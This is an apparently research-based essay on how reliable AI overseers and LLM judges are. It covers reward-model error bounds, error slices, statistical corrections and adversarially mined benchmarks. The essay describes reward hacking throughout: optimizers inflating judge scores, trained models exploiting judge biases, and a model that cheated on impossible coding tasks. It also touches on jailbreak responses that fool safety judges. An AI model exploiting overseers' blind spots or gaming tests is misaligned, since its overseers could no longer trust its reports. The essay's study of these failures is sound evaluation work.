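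Suppose a training data distribution gives every possible action in every situation some probability, however small. Then for any limit on regret above zero, there is an error level ε such that every reward model with an average error of at most ε keeps regret below the limit. But the required ε depends on the distribution. If ε is fixed first, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model can have an average error within ε and still lead to high regret. This is possible whenever the situations and actions involved in some bad way of behaving together make up less than ε of the training data.

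In a summary of the paper, its first author, Lukas Fluri, gives a bound that shows how small the error must be. Regret stays below *L* if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range *J* / range *R*) × min *D* × *L*.

Here γ is the rate at which later rewards lose value, range *J* is the gap in total value between the best and worst behavior, and range *R* is the gap between the largest and smallest reward for one action. The important term is min *D*, the probability of the rarest action in the training data. The bound can't be loosened by more than a factor of √2, so the average error developers can tolerate depends on how rare that action is.

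Suppose a chatbot can answer a dangerous question in 1,000 styles that are equally common in the data. In 999 of them it refuses, which is worth 1, and in the last it gives harmful instructions, which is worth 0. A reward model scores every refusal correctly but gives the harmful style 1.1, so its average error is 1.1 × 0.001, or 0.11%. The chatbot learns to choose the style with the highest score, so it gives harmful instructions every time, and its regret (the value lost by not refusing) is 1. The reward model's error on each style hasn't changed, but the harmful style now makes up 100% of answers instead of 0.1%.

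An average error below 0.1% would have prevented this, because raising the harmful style's score to match the refusals takes an average error of at least 0.1%. If the harmful style made up one answer in a million, the average error would have to be below one in a million. Better data may not help, because if there are 1,000 or more separate harmful styles, at least one must make up 0.1% of the data or less, however the developers choose their examples. Fluri gives the example of a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space, which few training sets will contain.

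Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its behavior before training. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar failures remain possible under this penalty if the original model rarely produces the bad answers. Their negative results all concern the worst case, so they show that a reward model with a low average error could mislead the system it trains, but not how often this happens. Fluri and colleagues call these results only weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

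*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that raised a judge's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating phrases the judge rewarded, without a real improvement. Using a panel of judges does not always prevent this. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training against three judges led them to accept more wrong answers, and a fourth judge not used in training also accepted more.

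Systematic false alarms can also spread through training. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), when judges doubt the same kind of correct answer, the trained model learns to refuse, and using several judges does not prevent this.

However, the outcome depends on the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), systems trained against judges that did not reason before answering exploited those judges heavily, while systems trained against reasoning judges also improved according to a separate, stronger judge. That judge was another language model, so if it shared a weakness with the reasoning judges, systems that exploited the weakness would have appeared to improve.

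The same selection can occur with human reviewers even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues discuss AI safety research tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. They expect training on human approval to leave the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss on these tasks.

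A hypothetical example shows how quickly this could make a measured miss rate obsolete. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of an AI system's 900 obvious mistakes and 20% of its 100 subtle ones, and each round of training eliminates exactly the mistakes they caught.

| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Share caught | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 900 | 100 | 88% | 125 |
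| After one round | 45 | 80 | 47% | 66 |
| After two rounds | 2 | 64 | 23% | 51 |

The reviewers are as skilled at the end as at the beginning, and training has done some good, since fewer mistakes get through. But anyone still relying on the original 88% figure after two rounds would expect about eight of the 66 remaining mistakes to get through, when 51 actually do. The table also assumes that training creates no new subtle mistakes, which may be too optimistic.

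Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes that people would not think to look for. One of their examples is an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later experiments would eventually expose such mistakes in most fields, but in safety research a developer might release a dangerous model first. So far this is mainly an argument, because the evidence they cite, such as a model that tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, consists largely of misbehavior that is still easy to catch.

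### When the average can be trusted

A defender of averages can correctly reply that all of these examples involve uneven errors or a changing mix of cases. If an overseer has the same error rate on every slice, that rate is also its average for any mix of slices. If the rates differ but the mix is stable, the average still predicts how many errors the overseer will make, though not on which slices. Knowing the number is enough when all errors are about equally harmful.

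The miss rate and the false alarm rate must each be even across slices, because an overseer that approves everything can still be equally accurate on every slice.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of looking for uneven errors. Experts can label subsets in advance, which finds only the subsets they think of. They can read through the errors and look for a pattern, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing chest drains. They can also use a clustering algorithm to group similar cases, then compare error rates between the groups. Clustering worked well on the chest X-rays, where 84% of the pneumothorax cases in a low-error group had drains, compared with 17% in a high-error group. On the X-rays of limbs it found almost nothing. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason clustering can fail. Clustering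 relies on a network's internal description of each image, and training causes networks to leave out the variations in image quality that may be causing the errors.

Anyone who compares many slices will find some that look bad by chance. With 50 slices of 100 cases each and a true error rate of 2% in every slice, two or three slices will probably have five errors or more. A suspicious slice therefore needs a second test on new cases.

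Repeating the judgement can reveal concentrated errors even when nobody knows which group of cases to check. If an overseer errs at random on 2% of cases, it should err again on only about 2% of those cases when it judges them a second time. If it repeats most of its errors, the errors are tied to particular cases, and someone should read those cases to see what they have in common. If an LLM judge always gives the same answer to the same input, the test requires reworded cases or a second judge. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A wrong label also produces the same error every time, so whoever reads the cases should check the labels too.

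Checking that the mix is stable is easier, because developers can compare the shares of known slices between the test set and actual use without knowing whether any verdict was right. This comparison won't reveal a new slice that nobody has defined, so developers also have to draw a random sample of recent cases, including ones the overseer passed, and get the ground truth from people or tests that played no part in training. They should do this after every round of training against the overseer, when the mix is most likely to shift towards the kinds of cases it misjudges. The average alone is slow to reveal such a shift. If the bad slice in the first example doubled from 3% to 6% of cases, accuracy would fall only from 98.0% to 96.5%.

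## Defining the hard and the high-stakes cases

To calculate a tail error rate, developers have to decide which cases belong to the tail. They can ask experts to rate difficulty, record how much time or skill a check takes, look for disagreement among labellers, sort cases by type of error or by the harm a miss would do, or use software to search for groups with many errors. These methods pick out different cases, and each can mislead.

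### Difficulty, effort and disagreement

Experts can rate difficulty with little effort before any overseer has seen the cases, but the cases they call hard may not be the ones that cause errors. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) describe 110 questions about the EU's AI Act, which annotators rated easy, medium or hard. Eight AI assistants answered them and missed at least one required point on 17% of easy questions, 16% of medium ones and 31% of hard ones. These ratings concern the difficulty of answering, but ratings of cases for an overseer could fail in the same way.

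The hard questions also had more required points, 3.7 on average compared with 1.8 for the easy ones. If assistants missed each point 10% of the time on all questions, they would fail about 17% of easy questions and 32% of hard ones. When Virgolin and colleagues controlled for the number of points, the link between rated difficulty and failure was no longer statistically significant. Assistants may have failed the hard questions more often mainly because those questions had more required points.

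Recording the time a check takes is less subjective, but it requires checkers of known ability, since a check may take long because the checker is slow rather than because the case is hard. For a human study of maths answers, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test in mathematics and reading. Checking time also depends on length, so a long log with one obvious deletion takes a while to read even though judging it requires little skill.

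Developers can have a model estimate the skill required instead, though the estimate may be poor. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o score the subtlety of each planted error from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that finding it required expertise in the subject. The scores predicted judges' mistakes only weakly, with a rank correlation of about 0.12 in absolute value (1 would be perfect). When a different model planted the errors in 200 of the items, the average subtlety score hardly changed, but the judges' accuracy fell by an average of 17.8 percentage points.

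Defining hard cases by disagreement among labellers requires no extra labelling if several people have already labelled each case. But people may disagree because a case has no single right answer, and they may agree on cases that models get wrong. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, human disagreement explained only a small part of the errors the judges shared.

### Type of error and severity

Sorting by type of error requires test cases with known errors, usually planted ones, but it can show developers what to fix. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one clean note and one containing a single error. They tested eight LLM judge designs, which scored each note against the transcript of the consultation. Counting ties as half, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79–94% of the time when the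 error was an added or altered fact, but 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance would give 50%.

Fox and colleagues suspected that the question "is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to look for, so they had the judge list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best of the original scoring designs. The judge still missed most omissions, but examining them as a separate slice had led to a remedy. A slice of cases that people find hard might not have, because in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

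However, very different tasks can all be called "detecting omissions". In Li and colleagues' full benchmark, judges picked the better answer in 86–95% of pairs where the other answer left out an essential qualification. Those answers were a few sentences long, and the judge saw both side by side. The clinical judges saw one note at a time and had to compare it with a whole consultation. A developer can't assume that a judge that detects omissions on one benchmark will detect them in other tasks.

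How hard a type of error is to catch also depends on the overseer and what it can see. In Ghafouri's study, showing LLM judges the actual health-record data raised their score for telling records with misreported values from correct ones by 0.64 out of a possible 1, but adding the agent's reasoning lowered it by 0.18. A simple rule-based checker caught every skipped laboratory test but none of the wrong clinical codes, while the LLM judges caught about 95% of each.

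Grouping cases by severity requires a written scale of harm. When Fox and colleagues asked two frontier models to grade the importance of the same facts without one, the models' agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 with a written rubric, although that test also used a different pair of models and different facts. A clinician from outside the study later used the rubric to grade 12 findings. Nine of the clinician's grades matched the existing ones, and the other three were one grade off.

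When the two models still disagreed, Fox and colleagues used the lower grade. This keeps doubtful cases out of the critical slice but may exclude some critical ones. Someone deciding whether to accept an overseer might prefer the higher grade.

The most severe cases are often few and similar to one another. Ghafouri's study had only 12, so the 95% interval for one judge's miss rate on them ran from 8% to 67%. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends testing judges on known errors at all levels of severity. For riskier uses, it treats any untested critical safety dimension as a reason not to deploy.

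The overseer should not decide which cases are severe. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) discusses a model that looks for anaesthetic risks in patients' records, such as past exposure to the drug bleomycin. A judge caps the model's score if the model misses a critical risk. If the judge overlooks the same risk, the cap is not applied and the score stays high.

### Letting software find the slices

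Automatic slice discovery looks for groups of cases that nobody thought to define. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) formally defines the aim as finding a slice whose average loss must exceed the average over all cases by a set margin, and whose cases should have enough in common for a person to interpret. The method needs labelled test results and a measure of how similar two cases are. It can only find kinds of error already in the data, as *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) points out.

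*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such slices. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs in which an image model had often failed to detect an object, and described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy for that object.

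By this test, 73% of descriptions were correct for slices from one algorithm (Domino), 49% for another (PlaneSpot) and 35% for random samples of the model's errors. Only Domino was significantly better than the random samples. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a slice's 20 photographs were no more likely to be correct. The three students who saw each slice all described the same group only a quarter of the time.

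Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms are designed to return the cases with the most errors. If a model misses some stop signs in snow, an algorithm may return mostly those and leave out the snowy photographs that the model got right. The slice then has a high error rate even if snow makes no difference to the model's accuracy. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats discovered slices as a source of hypotheses, which developers should test on all the cases that fit the slice's description.

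Methods for language models have similar limits. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to name the skill each test question requires, groups the skills into a tree, and looks for branches where accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. On one maths benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that needed trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues check the weaknesses on a separate test set but do not correct for the number of branches examined. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) defines a weakness as a group whose average score is at or below the 25th percentile, so even a model that does well everywhere could have "weaknesses".

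A slice defined before the test deserves more trust because the results can't affect which cases it includes. If software or a person chooses a slice for its high error rate, that rate includes any bad luck that helped get it chosen, so it will tend to be lower on new cases. Redrawing a slice's boundaries after seeing which cases went wrong has the same effect.

### Seven judges and eight conditions

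In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li and colleagues fixed their slices in advance. They tested seven LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 on 2,092 base items, each pairing a correct answer with a flawed one. Newer models have since replaced these judges, and Li and colleagues advise remeasuring the profiles whenever a judge changes.

A profile covers eight conditions. Four measure the judge's accuracy on one type of planted error each: an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, a claim without its hedges, or a missing qualification. Each of these four has 523 items. Three more conditions test whether a judge that picks the correct answer still does so after rewriting in a more polished style, lengthening the flawed answer to about twice its original length, or swapping the positions of the two answers. The judge must be right both before and after the change. In the eighth, another model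 checks whether the judge's explanation for a correct verdict identifies the actual error.

Most judges scored over 90% on most conditions, so Li and colleagues made two harder subsets. The first contains the 245 items that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. This is a simple way to search for failures, but it is circular, because a judge's own mistakes help select the items it is then scored on. GPT-4o-mini scored 67% on invented facts in the full benchmark and 12.5% in this subset.

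Defining the hard subset as the items that existing judges got wrong also makes new judges look better by comparison. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, with no overlap. The hard subset then has 200 items, and each judge scores 50% on it. A third judge with the same 10% error rate would score about 90% if its errors were independent of theirs, because the subset leaves out most of its mistakes.

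No judge's verdict affected which items were chosen for the second subset. Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the flawed one, which worked for 139 of about 288 items. The subset is still not fully independent of the judges, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of them.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with 95% intervals in brackets for the second subset.

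| Judge | Overall, second subset (139 items) | Omissions, second subset (30) | Omissions, first subset (39) | Omissions, full benchmark (523) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3 (70–82) | 36.7 (23–52) | 59.2 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3 (65–79) | 38.3 (23–53) | 56.4 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2 (64–78) | 38.3 (22–53) | 61.5 | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1 (63–77) | 33.3 (18–48) | 70.5 | 93 |
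| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3 (62–75) | 56.7 (42–72) | 66.7 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 (53–67) | 36.7 (23–52) | 64.1 | 94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 (44–59) | 51.7 (38–65) | 62.8 | 95 |

On the second subset, the best judge overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 36.7% on omissions, while the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, scored 51.7%. GPT-4o-mini's overall score of 51.1% suggests that it was doing little more than guessing on the whole subset, so its higher score on omissions doesn't show that it is good at noticing them. The omissions slice is also tiny, with only 30 pairs, each judged in both orders. The gap between the two judges is nine verdicts out of 60, and their intervals overlap. The figures do support the conclusion that Sonnet's large overall lead was no help on omissions.

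The full benchmark is better evidence because it has 523 omission pairs. Sonnet was again the best judge overall, at 97%, but it scored 86% on omissions while the other six scored 92–95%. This may be partly because the weaker judges benefit from a bias toward longer answers. Deleting a qualification tends to shorten an answer, so a judge with this bias will often pick the complete one without noticing what the other lacks. The judges that padding misled most tended to do best on omissions (a rank correlation of −0.75 across the seven).

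A more specific finding did not replicate. On the first subset, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet on omissions by 11.3 points, which might have led a developer to choose the cheaper model for work where missing qualifications matter. On the second subset, Sonnet was 3.4 points ahead, a difference well within the noise.

Li and colleagues also compared the judges on JudgeBench, an existing set of 350 answer pairs, and on JudgeBench-Pro, a set of 1,178 pairs altered to exploit judges' biases. On JudgeBench, Sonnet picked the better answer in both presentation orders 68.3% of the time and Haiku 66.4%, so they looked about equally accurate. On JudgeBench-Pro, Sonnet fell to 34.5% and Haiku to 15.6%. Across the three conditions used in both benchmarks, the average drop ranged from 10.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.0 points for Haiku.

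The judges' scores fell by an average of 30.7 points for correctness in both orders, 28.4 on knowledge questions and 25.1 on reasoning questions. The seven judges ranked the same on both benchmarks by the both-orders measure, so JudgeBench would have ranked them correctly, but it would not have shown how unreliable some of them could become. Other kinds of attack might produce different falls.

### Testing many slices at once

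Suppose an overseer has a true error rate of 5% on every slice, and its developers test 20 slices of 50 cases each. The chance that a given slice shows six or more errors, which is 12% or more, is 3.8%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.038)^20 ≈ 0.54.

So more often than not, the developers will find a slice that appears to have more than twice the overall error rate, although no slice actually does. They may also invent a plausible explanation for why the overseer makes more errors there.

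The simplest remedy is to test fewer slices and, before running the test, to write down each slice and the error rate that would count as a failure. Developers can still look for other slices afterwards if they label the results as exploratory. Ghafouri did this with the comparison between the most severe errors and the rest.

A second remedy is to require stronger evidence from each slice. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm, say 5%, by the number of slices. With 20 slices, a result in any one slice counts only if it would occur by chance at most 0.25% of the time, which here means at least nine errors out of 50. In a study by Fox and colleagues, judges seemed to flag complete omissions more often than partial ones (p = 0.022), but correcting for 24 such comparisons raised the p-value to 0.54.

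Corrections also make real problems harder to find. A slice with a true error rate of 15%, three times the rate elsewhere, would show nine or more errors only about a third of the time.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of flags that are false, rather than the chance of any false flag. Developers calculate how likely each slice's result would be if nothing were wrong, then rank the slices from least to most likely. With 20 slices and a limit of 10%, the slice in place *k* passes if its likelihood is at most *k* × 0.5%. The last slice that passes is flagged, along with every slice ranked before it. A single slice with seven errors would not be flagged, because the likelihood of that result is 1.2% and the limit in first place is 0.5%. Three such slices would all be flagged, because the limit in third place is 1.5%. *Empirical Likelihood-Based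 Fairness Auditing* (2026) and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) both use this procedure to audit many subgroups.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) argues that flagging a group and certifying it call for different standards, because a false certificate does more harm than a false flag. Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts reoffending, for 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. To flag groups with unusually high false positive rates, they allowed 10% of flags to be false on average. For certification, they calculate bounds that hold for all groups at once with a stated confidence. Accepting an overseer is a kind of certification, so its high-stakes slices should be held to the stricter standard, although the resulting bounds on small slices may be too loose to be useful.

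The third remedy is to retest on fresh data. Developers collect 50 new cases for every slice that shows six or more errors, and accept the result only if the new cases also show six or more. If all 20 slices are sound, the chance of any false alarm falls from 54% to about 3%, and developers need new cases for fewer than one slice on average. A slice with a true error rate of 15% would fail both tests 61% of the time, much better than the 33% under the Bonferroni correction. The new cases have to fit a description written after the first test, and whoever collects them should not know the overseer's verdicts.

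### Hard cases and disputed labels

An overseer can also appear to fail on a slice because the labels are doubtful. In the study by Virgolin and colleagues, the two questions that the AI assistants failed most often were about whether certain AI systems count as high-risk under the AI Act. The marking criteria required a clear "no", but the assistants tended to answer "not necessarily". They failed in 45 of 48 judgements on one question and 43 of 48 on the other. Virgolin and colleagues concede that these failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference. A hard slice built from the most-failed questions would include both.

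Something similar may have happened with the constructed omissions of Li and colleagues, on which five of the seven judges scored below 40%, worse than guessing. The added facts may have distracted the judges from the missing qualification. But the answer labeled better now also had a flaw, and an expert might reasonably prefer the other one. Experts could help settle this by comparing the 30 pairs without seeing the labels.

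*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why human ratings vary. People may interpret the case or the instructions differently, make a mistake, or find two answers reasonable and have to choose one. In the third situation, people might usually choose "toxic" for a borderline comment and a model "not toxic", and the model will seem wrong although both accept either answer. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable answer.

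To separate hard cases from ambiguous ones, developers can first ask the same labellers to judge a case again later without seeing their first answers, which exposes slips. They can then give the labellers more time and better evidence, such as the result of running a command in a copy of the system. If the labellers now agree, the case was hard but has a right answer. If careful labellers still disagree, or mark several answers as reasonable, the case is ambiguous, and clearer instructions may be the only way to resolve it.

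Agreement is not enough if everyone relies on a bad source. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinicians' reference notes from two public datasets against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Because the transcripts could settle the matter, those notes were wrong. The evaluation itself can also be at fault, as it was in an automatically discovered group of failures that *FailureScope* (2026) describes, where a judge's verdicts differed from execution results by 73 to 100 percentage points.

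Suppose an overseer is wrong on 40 of 100 hard cases. Experts find that 30 of the cases have more than one defensible verdict, and that these account for 25 of the errors. The other 15 errors are on the 70 clear cases, so the overseer's error rate there is 21%, about half the 40% rate for the full set.

Developers should report ambiguous cases separately rather than delete them, particularly when the stakes are high. If experts can't agree on whether a command would destroy customers' data, an overseer that approves it without asking anyone has still made a mistake. The right verdict may be to refer such cases to a person, and developers can measure how often the overseer does so.

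## Building a test set by searching for failures

If an overseer errs on 1% of cases, developers have to label about 1,000 random cases to find ten errors. They can find more by searching for cases where overseers fail and collecting them in an adversarially mined test set. The search starts with a pool of candidate cases and keeps those that pass a filter based on what one or more models get wrong. A score on the resulting set depends on the filter as well as the overseer.

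### Writing and filtering cases to defeat a model

Early mined sets tested language understanding rather than oversight. For Adversarial NLI, which appeared in 2020, people wrote pairs of sentences, and a model had to decide whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains that the writers learned at once whether the model had answered correctly and had an incentive to find pairs that it got wrong. From the second of the three rounds on, the model had already trained on the earlier pairs. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced an open web platform for collecting data in this way, over several rounds and against the best models of the time.

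AFLite, an algorithm from the same period, needs no writers. It takes a labelled dataset and a language model, called the adversary, which converts each item into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers then learn to predict the labels from these numbers, each training on a different random part of the data. If enough of the classifiers that didn't train on an item predict its label correctly, the algorithm removes the item as too easy. The process repeats until a round removes few items, and the remaining items form the new test set.

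Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite to filter only test items, and ran it on four datasets with 18 adversaries. On one dataset with three possible answers, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none of the same models scored above 45%.

### Deceptive answers and planted bugs

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, used a similar filter to test LLM judges. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of answers, and in each pair only one answer properly follows the instruction. They took the 100 "natural" pairs from existing datasets after removing or repairing pairs in which neither answer was clearly better.

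Zeng and colleagues built the 319 "adversarial" pairs from candidates in which the wrong answer looked more impressive. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The right answer is just "96", while the wrong one explains the general formula without working out the number. Four judges based on ChatGPT saw each candidate pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked the surviving pairs by hand. Experts who judged a sample of 80 pairs from the whole benchmark agreed with each other 94% of the time.

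The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Judge | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 77.0 | 32.6 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4 with an improved prompt | 96.0 | 82.8 |

ChatGPT's low score is partly an artefact of the filter, which had removed most of the pairs ChatGPT could judge correctly. But Llama 2 had no part in the filtering and did just as badly, so the pairs were deceptive for other models too. GPT-4, now obsolete like the other judges, did better with the improved prompt, which gave it explicit rules and had it write its own criteria and a reference answer first. Its accuracy rose by about ten points on the adversarial pairs but by only 2.5 on the natural ones, where it had little room to improve.

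In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted errors to train CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out bugs in code. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and described it as if they had found it in a review. They then ran a critic model on the code three times and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once.

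This filter is lenient, because a critic that finds a certain bug 80% of the time still has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of missing it at least once in three attempts. OpenAI also did not strictly enforce the filter. Even so, the bugs became noticeably subtler.

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had made and a human rater had already noticed. These bugs were more natural than the planted ones, but less severe and easier for people to find. The set also excludes any bug that every rater overlooked. The planted bugs probably make reviewing look harder than it is and the noticed bugs make it look easier, so neither set shows how often a reviewer misses bugs in ordinary code.

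Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but 63% of the time on natural ones. One likely reason is that most of CriticGPT's training data contained planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that one version had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Training an overseer on failures produced by a search can therefore make it worse at noticing other failures.

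### Searching for biases automatically

The searches so far relied on people, or on an existing dataset, to supply the difficult cases. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automate this step as well. Their method needs a judge to test, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, a list of seven known biases (such as a preference for longer answers) and a second model, the teacher. It then repeats these steps up to four times:

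1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to one of the listed biases, without correcting the answer.
2. The judge chooses between the answers and explains its choice. Where it chose wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning in more depth.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names biases that might account for the mistakes, and merges duplicates.
4. For each new bias, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in a second dataset, JudgeBench. If the judge makes more errors than it did on the original answers, the bias joins the list.

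Lai and colleagues found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open-weight judges. Rewriting answers to exploit these biases raised the judges' error rates on JudgeBench by an average of 6.9 percentage points. But step 4 accepts any increase, however small, so a bias with no real effect could pass about half the time by chance. The 6.9-point figure also comes from the JudgeBench pairs used to select the biases, so it is probably somewhat too high.

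Lai and colleagues then used ten of the biases to build JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten versions of each of JudgeBench's 620 pairs, or 6,200 versions, and had the model Qwen3-32B judge each one in both orders. It was wrong in both orders on 1,341 of them. Human annotators removed 163 of these because the two answers were equivalent, which left 1,178. About one in eight of the apparent failures was therefore a faulty test item.

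The error rates of five stronger judges averaged 25.9 points higher on JudgeBench-Pro than on JudgeBench. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of pairs, while the best of the five, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, was wrong on 20.4%. The ten biases were originally found in a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so a search on a small model can find weaknesses in much better ones.

### Cases that several judges get wrong

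Developers can also filter with a panel of judges and keep the cases that most of the panel gets wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses this approach to build JudgeStressTest, a set of responses that safety judges tend to misclassify. The researchers collected four language models' responses to harmful requests, including some written to get around the models' safeguards. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful, rating 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless.

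The researchers then collected a set of responses, half harmful and half harmless, and had four other judges classify them. JudgeStressTest consists of the 971 responses on which at most one of the four agreed with the human label. Testing the same four judges on this set would be pointless, because at most one of them is right about each response, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 25%.

To test whether the items were also hard for other judges, the researchers selected items using three of the four judges and scored the one held out. When held out, three of the judges were right on 17%, 23% and 30% of the responses that the other judges had all misclassified, compared with 51% to 59% on the whole balanced set. The held-out judge's own mistakes had not affected the selection, so scores this far below chance indicate that the judges share many of their errors.

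The "coin flip" in the title refers to the judges' accuracy on the balanced set, which came only from responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. The set leaves out plain refusals, which make up most responses and are easy for judges to classify, so a judge's accuracy on everything a model writes would be higher. It also leaves out every harmful response that StrongREJECT missed. But safety benchmarks often count an attack as successful if a judge flags even one of many responses, so their results depend on the flagged responses, most of which were harmless.

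Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, studied judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on an Android phone. Annotators labelled 931 records of such attempts as successes or failures. Wang and colleagues tested six judging methods, each with five language models, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. For two of the models, they looked for "hard-core" failures, records that at least four of five existing methods judged wrongly.

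| Model used by the judges | Hard-core failures | Failed tasks passed | Successful tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| In both sets | 22 | 17 | 5 |

If the five methods had made errors independently, at the rates Wang and colleagues measured, they would have produced only about three hard-core failures with GPT-5-mini and four with Qwen. Qwen actually had 78, so changing the method does little for these cases. It helps more to switch models, since 56 of the 78 are not on GPT-5-mini's list.

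The choice of model also determines which errors the test set contains. A set mined with GPT-5-mini would consist mainly of false alarms, and a set mined with Qwen almost entirely of misses. The second would be much more useful for testing whether an overseer passes failed tasks. The 22 shared cases are more than five times the number expected by chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that these cases are ambiguous, so they need a second look before anyone counts them as errors.

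Reading the failures also suggested remedies. In 12 of the 48 cases with GPT-5-mini, the judges relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. Showing them more screenshots might fix this. In 54 of the 78 cases with Qwen, the judges accepted a result that was incomplete or broke a condition of the task, such as a requirement to find the *nearest* car park.

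### What a mined score means

A judge's error rate on a mined set covers only the cases that passed the filter, so it can be very different from the judge's error rate in use. Qwen3-32B was wrong in both orders on 1,178 of the 6,200 rewritten pairs, or 19%, counting only the failures that people confirmed. JudgeBench-Pro contains only those 1,178 pairs, so Qwen3-32B's error rate on it is 100%. The 19% is not a rate in use either, because all 6,200 pairs had been rewritten to mislead a judge.

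The error rate found by searching for human mistakes depends on how the search was done. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who could read its critique confirmed a serious one in 24% of cases. That figure covers only the answers CriticGPT had criticized, so it isn't the share of all flawless-looking answers that raters had wrongly approved. Second raters who worked without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to 6%. A red team's miss rate for Claude Code's action classifier also depends on how the team searched.

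Selection inflates the error rate even further if a judge is noisy, meaning it can give different verdicts on the same case. Suppose a judge sees 10,000 cases. It is wrong half the time, at random, on 200 hard cases and 1% of the time on the other 9,800. In one run it makes about 100 errors on the hard cases and 98 on the easy ones, for an error rate of about 2%. The developers collect these 198 failures in a test set and run the judge on them again.

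| Cases | Number | Expected errors when rerun | Error rate when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 10,000 | 198 | 2% |
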